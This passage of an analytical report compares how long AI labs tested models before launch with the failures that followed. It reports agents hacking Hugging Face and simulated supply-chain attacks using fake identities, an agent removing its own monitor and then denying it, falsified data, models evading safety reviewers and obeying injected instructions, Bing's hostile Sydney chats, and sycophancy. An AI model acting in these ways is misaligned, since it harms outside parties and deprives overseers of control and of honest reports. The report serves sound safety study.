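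OpenAI's explanation is more convincing, although a company would be unlikely to admit that it had closed a product because of the harm it caused. Falling downloads and scarce computing power are enough reason to close an expensive app. OpenAI had also published rules allowing uploads of other people's photographs the day before, which a company retreating from deepfakes would have been unlikely to do. The backlash may have made OpenAI less willing to keep Sora, but the closure should not count as evidence of a safety failure.

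Sora's effects continued after the app closed. Gregory, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, argued that Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure whether what they were watching was real.

### What else changed between the two Soras

Testing time was only one of the differences between the two launches, and it is the least well documented.

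| | First Sora at launch | Sora 2 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Product red teaming from September to December; nine months of early access | Length not disclosed; app project began 88 days before launch |
| Realism | No sound; often unrealistic movement | Synchronised sound; more accurate movement |
| Access | Paying subscribers aged 18 or over | Free app, by invitation; teenagers allowed |
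| Sharing | Website with feeds of users' videos | Social app with a TikTok-like feed |
| Real people | Uploads limited to a small pilot group | Cameos of users who consented |
| Visible watermark | Optional for paying users | On every video |

Better realism made the fake protest videos possible. If the first Sora could not have made them, red teaming explains little of its clean record on faked news videos. Free access and the feed increased exposure, and NewsGuard reported a million downloads in five days. The app also encouraged people to make videos. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sahai said nearly everyone who got past the invitation screen created something on the first day.

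The likeness feature is harder to judge. OpenAI's consent rules gave users more control over their cameos than an ordinary deepfake tool would have, and the worst documented abuse involved dead people who had no cameo. But the feature made videos of real people the main point of the app, whereas the first Sora had barred most users from uploading pictures of people. That restriction probably prevented more impersonation than any filter did, and OpenAI could have kept it in 2025 without any extra testing.

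Some of the harm might have happened without Sora 2. Farid did not consider it uniquely dangerous and pointed out that Google's Veo 3 was a comparable advance. If people who wanted to fake a protest could have used Veo 3 instead, delaying Sora 2 would have prevented fewer fakes than the number made with Sora 2 suggests.

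## gpt-oss, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: the delays of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable language models, on 5 August 2025, about three weeks late. Because people can download the models, OpenAI cannot shut them down as it could Sora. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, the concern was hacking, at first by users and later by the models themselves.

### gpt-oss: a release OpenAI could not take back

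A downloadable model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy and run on their own machines. OpenAI therefore cannot ban a user's account or put a filter between the user and the model. It can publish a corrected version, but the faulty one stays wherever people have saved it. The model's tendency to refuse some requests is also stored in the weights, and anyone with the file can remove it with further training.

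OpenAI therefore tested what malicious users might turn gpt-oss into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text.

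Both versions did worse than OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which its risk framework requires stronger safeguards. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other downloadable models at the time.

This is a better test for a downloadable model than counting refusals, because it assumes the refusals will disappear. But it measured the strongest attack OpenAI could mount in the summer of 2025, and people can keep training the same model with newer methods indefinitely. It is also unclear how much of the work took place during the three added weeks.

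Outsiders soon confirmed the assumption. Within days of the release, people were sharing copies that no longer refused requests. Within two weeks, VentureBeat reported that the researcher Jack Morris had removed much of the smaller model's safety training, turning it back into something like a raw text predictor. The altered model could also reproduce passages from copyrighted books. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin et al., 2025) reports a subtler fault in the smaller model, which could focus so heavily on a numerical target that it ignored a safety instruction given alongside it.

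OpenAI had warned that attackers could retrain the models, so the loss of refusals is a known failure with a severity of 1. The fixation on targets looks like an untested failure. OpenAI also sponsored a $500,000 public contest to find new faults, but opened it at release, too late for the results to change the file people were downloading.

### GPT-5.6: tested for misuse, in trouble for something else

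US officials feared that people would use GPT-5.6 for cyberattacks, and the largest known part of OpenAI's testing was an automated search for jailbreaks that would allow such attacks. OpenAI also introduced activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal signals while it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a second check.

In OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), the automated monitor that had labelled the gpt-oss delay a hazard classified the government's intervention as background information. A tally of hazards would therefore include the gpt-oss delay but not the one involving the government.

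OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. On 11 July, OpenAI agents (models that work through tasks on their own using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database inferred that date from Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model took part, and the research model was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI said it was running a routine test of hacking skill in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents unexpectedly began communicating with one another, and their attempts to solve the test led them into Hugging Face's systems.

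This was an accident in internal testing, so it does not count as a failure of the GPT-5.6 launch. The test had removed safeguards that were in place for customers, and OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. But one of the two models was already on sale, and the incident revealed a tendency that the search for jailbreaks was not designed to find.

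Outside testers saw the same tendency that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reported that the institute had reviewed 122 runs across seven models, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off. These conditions were again looser than a customer's. The most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

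The most detailed evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol came from tests that OpenAI developed for its successor. After the Hugging Face incident, the company took the hardest problems from the same hacking test and added a second, forbidden target to each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting.

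In another test, Sol had to do a browsing task near a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates do not predict how often it occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI had tracked some kinds of misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the user or developer intended) in earlier models. But it designed these two tests for Astra, after Sol's launch, so the faults are best graded as untested failures with a severity of 1. Testers would probably have missed them in another fortnight of looking for jailbreaks, but might have found them in a week of testing forbidden targets if somebody had thought of that test before the accident prompted it.

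### What "Critical" means

OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out the "Critical" rating for Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

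OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

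Astra also scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI warns that some of those flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory.

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so at launch the rating rested largely on OpenAI's own expert tests. Later evidence from AISI supports the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model some extra access.

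### What OpenAI added before releasing Astra

OpenAI prepared for the risk that a criminal would use Astra for an attack and the risk that Astra would attack something on its own. Only the first had featured much in the GPT-5.6 delay.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to apply a stricter rule to accounts that look risky. It initially restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to add a programme for vetted defenders later. In one measured part of the automated red teaming, just running Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The automated red teaming found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it addressed. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

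OpenAI added a monitor to guard against unauthorised actions by the model. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor intervenes. What the monitor can do also depends on how a customer connects to the model, and in some cases it can raise an alert but cannot stop the task automatically.

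OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent.

As part of the August slowdown, OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August, but that run was only for future versions of Astra. Meanwhile, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because its time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. A longer delay gives outside testers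 more time only if the developer hands over the model early.

### Astra's results at launch

OpenAI and outside groups compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests. In all the rows below, a lower figure is better.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
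| Attacked a forbidden target during a hacking test | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks, with the default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in other content, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

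OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them, which makes the improvement more convincing. The third result covers only two planted targets, and OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on them does not mean Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

In the jailbreak tests, Astra refused 97.3 percent of prompts seeking high-risk help with biology, while Sol refused only 5.8 percent. OpenAI had automated attackers write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to score badly. The same applies to their refusal rates for cyberattack requests. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. SecureBio's test, which was not designed to defeat earlier models, showed a much smaller gain.

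OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in ordinary coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models generate a new one, while a language model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

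Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. That is about one flag in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. Milder flags fell from 19.46 percent of tasks for Sol to 13.62 percent for Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. In one of the serious cases, a user had asked for an urgent change and Astra altered a safeguard that was blocking it.

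The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to a suspected test. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, the gap was slightly wider, at 57 percent.

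OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra's written reasoning reveals less to monitors than Sol's does. The flags depended on that reasoning, so some of the fall may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

### The British test that pointed the other way

AISI's result in the last row of the table contradicts the general picture. To test whether Astra would attack something outside its task, the institute gave it very hard simulated hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often did, using a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on.

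Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it took a smaller set of tests. Astra created fake identities to get its code accepted and sometimes argued against accurate security reviews. The tests were simulations run with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and they affected no real project.

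AISI had tested the model before its release, and OpenAI described this failure in the system card on launch day. OpenAI gave a rate of 12 percent there (60 of 499 runs), and AISI's figure of 29.2 percent appeared only on 28 September, 25 days after launch. The two figures probably reflect different scenarios or different ways of grading. Anyone who relied on the system card in early September would have expected the failure less than half as often as AISI later reported.

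Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks. In the runs behind OpenAI's figure, a more explicit ban on using the internet cut attacks from 60 to 2 in about 500 runs. For its own report, AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble and told the model that anything not listed was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A careful customer could therefore remove most, but not all, of the risk.

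Astra often asked for permission first. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated this as consent even after noting that no human had written it.

It is unclear why Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Part of the reason may be that Astra is more capable, since a supply-chain attack has many steps and a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. OpenAI also penalises cheating during training, which may have taught Astra not to tamper with the test's own systems without teaching it not to attack outsiders.

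Astra may instead have attacked because it had realised that its surroundings were simulated. If so, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a real project. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team responsible for such tests, was not reassured, and noted in a post that Astra also attacked targets it had stated were real (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model's belief that it is in a test offers limited protection.

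### OpenAI's agent incidents, by model and date

OpenAI has published a long list of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. The incidents look less like a consequence of the Astra launch when sorted by the date they happened. News coverage in September and October 2026 suggested that link because most of them became public in those months.

| Date of event | Model | What happened | Made public |
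|---|---|---|---|
| From mid-May 2026 | Unspecified OpenAI agents | Made over 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki | Early September |
| June 2026 | Unspecified OpenAI agent | Accessed Australian government medical data | September |
| 11 July 2026 | Unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test | 16 July; attributed to OpenAI's models 21 July |
| Various, during training and evaluation | Unreleased models | Six cases, including hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online | Mid-September |
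| Months before disclosure | Unspecified OpenAI agents | Four cases involving financial, medical and government data | By 16 October |
| 3 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Switched off security alerts during a coding job | 20 October |
| 6 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Removed its own monitor during a coding job, then denied it | 20 October |

The wiki case became public because outside researchers documented it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it, on the grounds that it resembled problems the company had already shared. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, head of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. The list therefore depends on what OpenAI notices and decides to publish.

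OpenAI published the first six reports under its new framework in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The incidents involved unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). OpenAI disclosed four more in October, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered until months after they happened. By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

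The events in May and June came before the releases of GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September, so they cannot be failures after launch for either model. Many of them arose in training and evaluation, where OpenAI often removes the protections that customers have. They are still serious, and the Australian and Hugging Face cases affected real organisations. But they are evidence about how OpenAI secures its research, and a longer delay before a launch would not have helped the people affected unless it had also stopped the internal testing.

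Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model from the Astra family found signing keys that agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential, on a day when other agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI says Astra itself took no part in the Hugging Face incident.

The case of 6 October is the hardest to classify. Astra had been on sale for a month, and the agent was doing an ordinary coding job for a programmer at OpenAI. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. Three days earlier, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app had turned off the security alerts. OpenAI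 had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not rate either incident among its most severe. The company said it could not yet tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to avoid oversight. The false denial is more worrying than the removal because a programmer who believed it would have had no reason to check.

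Neither incident reached a customer, so neither is counted as a launch failure. The Astra case is still relevant to the product because it involved the released model doing the kind of work customers give it. It also fits OpenAI's forecast, so it would be a known failure if it were counted. OpenAI had listed disabling a monitoring system as an example of a level 3 action, and at the simulated rate, 10,000 coding tasks would produce about six actions that serious.

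OpenAI also corrected the system card after launch. On 9 September it added warnings about how much its alignment tests could prove, and on 22 September it revised Astra's health scores because it had set up the health tests incorrectly. Buyers who read the card on launch day therefore saw some incorrect scores, though nothing suggests that this hurt anyone.

### The autumn rise in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose markedly from September 2026. The rise coincided with OpenAI's release of a model with the highest hacking rating the company had ever given, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that tracks such attacks, offered another explanation on 24 November. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency linked the rise to attackers who combined automated tools with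 cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

That description does not fit Astra well. Astra is neither cheap nor open, its most advanced hacking abilities were restricted at launch, and an attacker who had them would probably not have used only familiar methods. Resold access could include Astra, so the agency's account does not rule it out, but the timing alone is not evidence that Astra was used. Attackers who wanted an open model in late 2026 could also choose far more capable ones than gpt-oss.

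Determining whether a particular model was to blame would require records of which model the attackers used. OpenAI can look for such use on its own servers, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model, which is another reason the post-launch record of gpt-oss is probably incomplete.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the launch that did not happen

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson's summary, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive, and to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

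This cancellation is the clearest case in which pre-launch testing changed what the public received. It is easy to overlook in a record of launches because a cancelled product has no users or failures. As a result of the decision, OpenAI lost a new model just before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

Jackson thought OpenAI's decision was right but that the company should not have been the one to make it, since a company under commercial pressure might decide differently next time and its competitors might not wait at all. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra appeared the same day as news of the cancellation. OpenAI had withheld one model for going beyond its instructions while continuing to sell Astra, which had done so in 29.2 percent of AISI's simulated runs. OpenAI has not published the cancelled model's scores in a form that would show how much worse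 it was.

OpenAI said it would keep building on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model while it worked on the faults. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

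If GPT-6.2 uses the same base as the cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI fixed most of that model's problems in under two months. That would make the delay worthwhile, but the fixes only brought the model back to roughly the standard of GPT-6 Astra, and the remaining omissions are a mild form of the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation. System card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also report more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, so it may behave differently from GPT-6 Astra outside the tests even where their scores are equal.

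## Launches that had little testing time

People mainly remember the quick launches that went wrong, so it is easy to accidentally bias a comparison between quick and delayed launches.

### Choosing the launches

Semafor recalled two notorious chatbots. Microsoft put one on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting slurs. The other, a Meta bot trained on scientific papers, invented a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Semafor did not report how long either company had tested its bot, and the only reason to pick these two is that they failed, so including them would make quick launches look worse than the evidence shows.

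The comparison group should include a launch only if a source documents that safety testing was short or absent, regardless of what happened after the launch. A lack of published information is not enough, because a company that publishes nothing about its tests may still have tested for months. The group excludes Sora 2 for this reason.

One tester's short access does not show that a launch had little testing time overall. The research group METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February 2025, but other testers may have had longer. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had held back for safety work, so a rule based on one tester's access would count Astra as both delayed for safety and launched with little testing time.

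The rule doesn't remove all the bias, because reporters tend to wait until something has gone wrong before asking how long a company tested. Evidence that appeared before a launch is better, but it exists only for o3.

| Product | Release | Evidence about testing | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023, to a waiting list | Months of red teaming, but a reported warning against rushing | Doubtful |
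| GPT-4o, text version | 13 May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risk | Yes, for those tests |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Some testers reported having days | Yes |
| GPT-4o flattery update | 24–25 April 2025 | No test for flattery; total testing time unknown | Doubtful |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | About 5,000 hours of red teaming | No |

### Bing Chat

Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, ran on an early version of GPT-4 and launched five weeks before OpenAI released that model. Microsoft did test it, though people often cite it as the classic rushed launch. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, deliberately without added safeguards. Specialists then attacked the chatbot itself in numerous rounds, while other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to break it. The work lasted roughly five months,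 but Microsoft did not say how much of that time was spent testing the finished chatbot.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* later summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing without further training. This warning about an unfinished model does not establish that testing was short, because a product can be tested for months and still launch before its developer has fixed the problems found.

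The best-known failure was a conversation on 14 February, a week after launch. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour chat in which Roose, a New York Times columnist, asked the bot about its hidden desires. The bot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It repeatedly declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. A safety filter deleted one of the most extreme messages after it appeared, but the conversation continued.

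Roose had been testing the bot's limits, but it was hostile to others too. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reported that it had insulted an Associated Press journalist's appearance and compared him to Hitler. Roose had trouble sleeping after his exchange with the bot, so the failure has a severity of 2.

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to copy the user's tone. On 17 February, ten days after launch and one day after Roose's column, it limited chats to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). By 25 March, Microsoft had raised the limits to 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's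 *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The new session limit was above the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so it had presumably made other fixes by then.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept, because the fault began to appear after about 15 questions, which a tester could have asked in half an hour. Thinking of the test was harder. Microsoft had not expected people to hold long, personal conversations with a search engine, so it had not tested for this failure.

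Microsoft had also received warnings. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* describes a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum from a user who complained that Sydney had become rude and called him "irrelevant and doomed". A second user reported similar replies from December and early January. According to Semafor, a customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said after the launch that the bot had run in several markets for a year with no such feedback, then admitted that his team had missed some cases. Extending the same trial by a month might only have produced more complaints that nobody acted on.

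It is unclear which model those users had. Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing chatbots in India in late 2020 with earlier models. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. The investigation found that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the companies' joint safety board. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed that the test had taken place. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by journalist Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved.

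Microsoft has stated that GPT-4 went through the joint board's review process. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test but before the February launch. Skipping a review is a failure of oversight, which is a separate issue from how long the testing lasted.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, played down the bad conversations as "literally a handful" among a million previews. How many people had long chats matters more. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If the million previews were a million conversations, about 10,000 were that long, and a handful of failures among 10,000 is a rate a hundred times higher. The true number of failures was probably higher still, since most users don't publish their transcripts.

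The waiting list limited exposure, and Microsoft imposed its cap before opening the chatbot to everyone. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product used on such a scale. The preview had testers in more than 169 countries, so it was closer to a public launch than to a small trial.

### GPT-4o: one week for the gravest risks

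The evidence for GPT-4o is firmer because OpenAI confirmed the main fact. A Washington Post report from summer 2024, reprinted by the Sun Journal, said OpenAI had fitted the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. These tests, the first big use of a new safety framework, covered dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry. One complained that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

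A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between its safety rules and its launch date.

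OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The company also committed to allowing more time in future, as it had already done in a safety update eight days after the launch (OpenAI, 2024).

The figure of one week describes only the catastrophic-risk tests on the near-final GPT-4o, so it is misleading for the product as a whole. More than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the model's risks by the time of that update, and OpenAI's external red teaming had begun in early March, about ten weeks before the text launch.

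Held added that OpenAI had delayed some multimedia features for further safety work. Advanced Voice Mode was among the features released later, so the model launched quickly in text but its speech feature was delayed.

None of the text version's documented failures involved the catastrophic harms that the hurried tests covered. The storytelling jailbreaks of May 2024, for example, got past ordinary refusals, and a second week of weapons and hacking tests would probably not have stopped them.

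In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had cut the model's safety testing from months to a week to launch before Google. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Other plaintiffs filed similar suits that November.

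If the allegations are true, the severity is 4, but it is still uncertain whether the missing weeks of testing contributed to the harm. The tests known to have been shortened were for misuse by would-be attackers and would not have simulated months of conversation with a distressed teenager. OpenAI also changed the model repeatedly after its launch, so the version he used in his last months was not the one the team had tested in May 2024. The plaintiffs could reply that a company in less of a hurry would have thought to test such conversations, and no evidence published so far settles whether that is true.

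### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

One of those changes, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, went wrong within days. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

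OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update passed nearly every check. It did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results of behaviour tests generally looked good. It was also checked for safety, mostly for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.

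Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

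The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night, about three days after the rollout began, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the first users had the faulty model for up to five days.

This was an untested failure. Its severity is hard to rate because OpenAI described the behaviour and the risks to mental health but did not identify anyone who was harmed. A rating of 2 seems reasonable for the discomfort OpenAI acknowledged, though bad advice can cause harm that nobody traces back to a chatbot.

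More testing time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently. A longer A/B test would have collected more evidence that people enjoyed the update, since the test roughly measured enjoyment. Using a few days to build a proper test for what made the testers uneasy might have stopped the launch. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results are good, and in some cases to offer new versions to volunteers first.

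The update also fits the comparison group poorly, because OpenAI said only that one kind of test was missing, not that testing was short. If one missing test were enough to make a launch quick, GPT-4 would also count as a quick launch, because OpenAI had not thoroughly tested its refusals in other languages.

Counting only the failed GPT-4o update would bring back the bias that the inclusion rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch, and it explained its review process in this much detail because one of them had failed. If all five went through a similar review, a fair count would be one withdrawal in five releases.

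### o3: days for some testers

o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, is the best case in the group. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released o3 five days later, on the date given in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). The reporters could not have chosen o3 because its launch had gone badly.

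The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts those days with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. People involved also said the testing was less thorough, and a former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

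"Days" did not describe everyone's access. METR's work on earlier versions of o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini, spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI. That is still short, but the testing found plenty:

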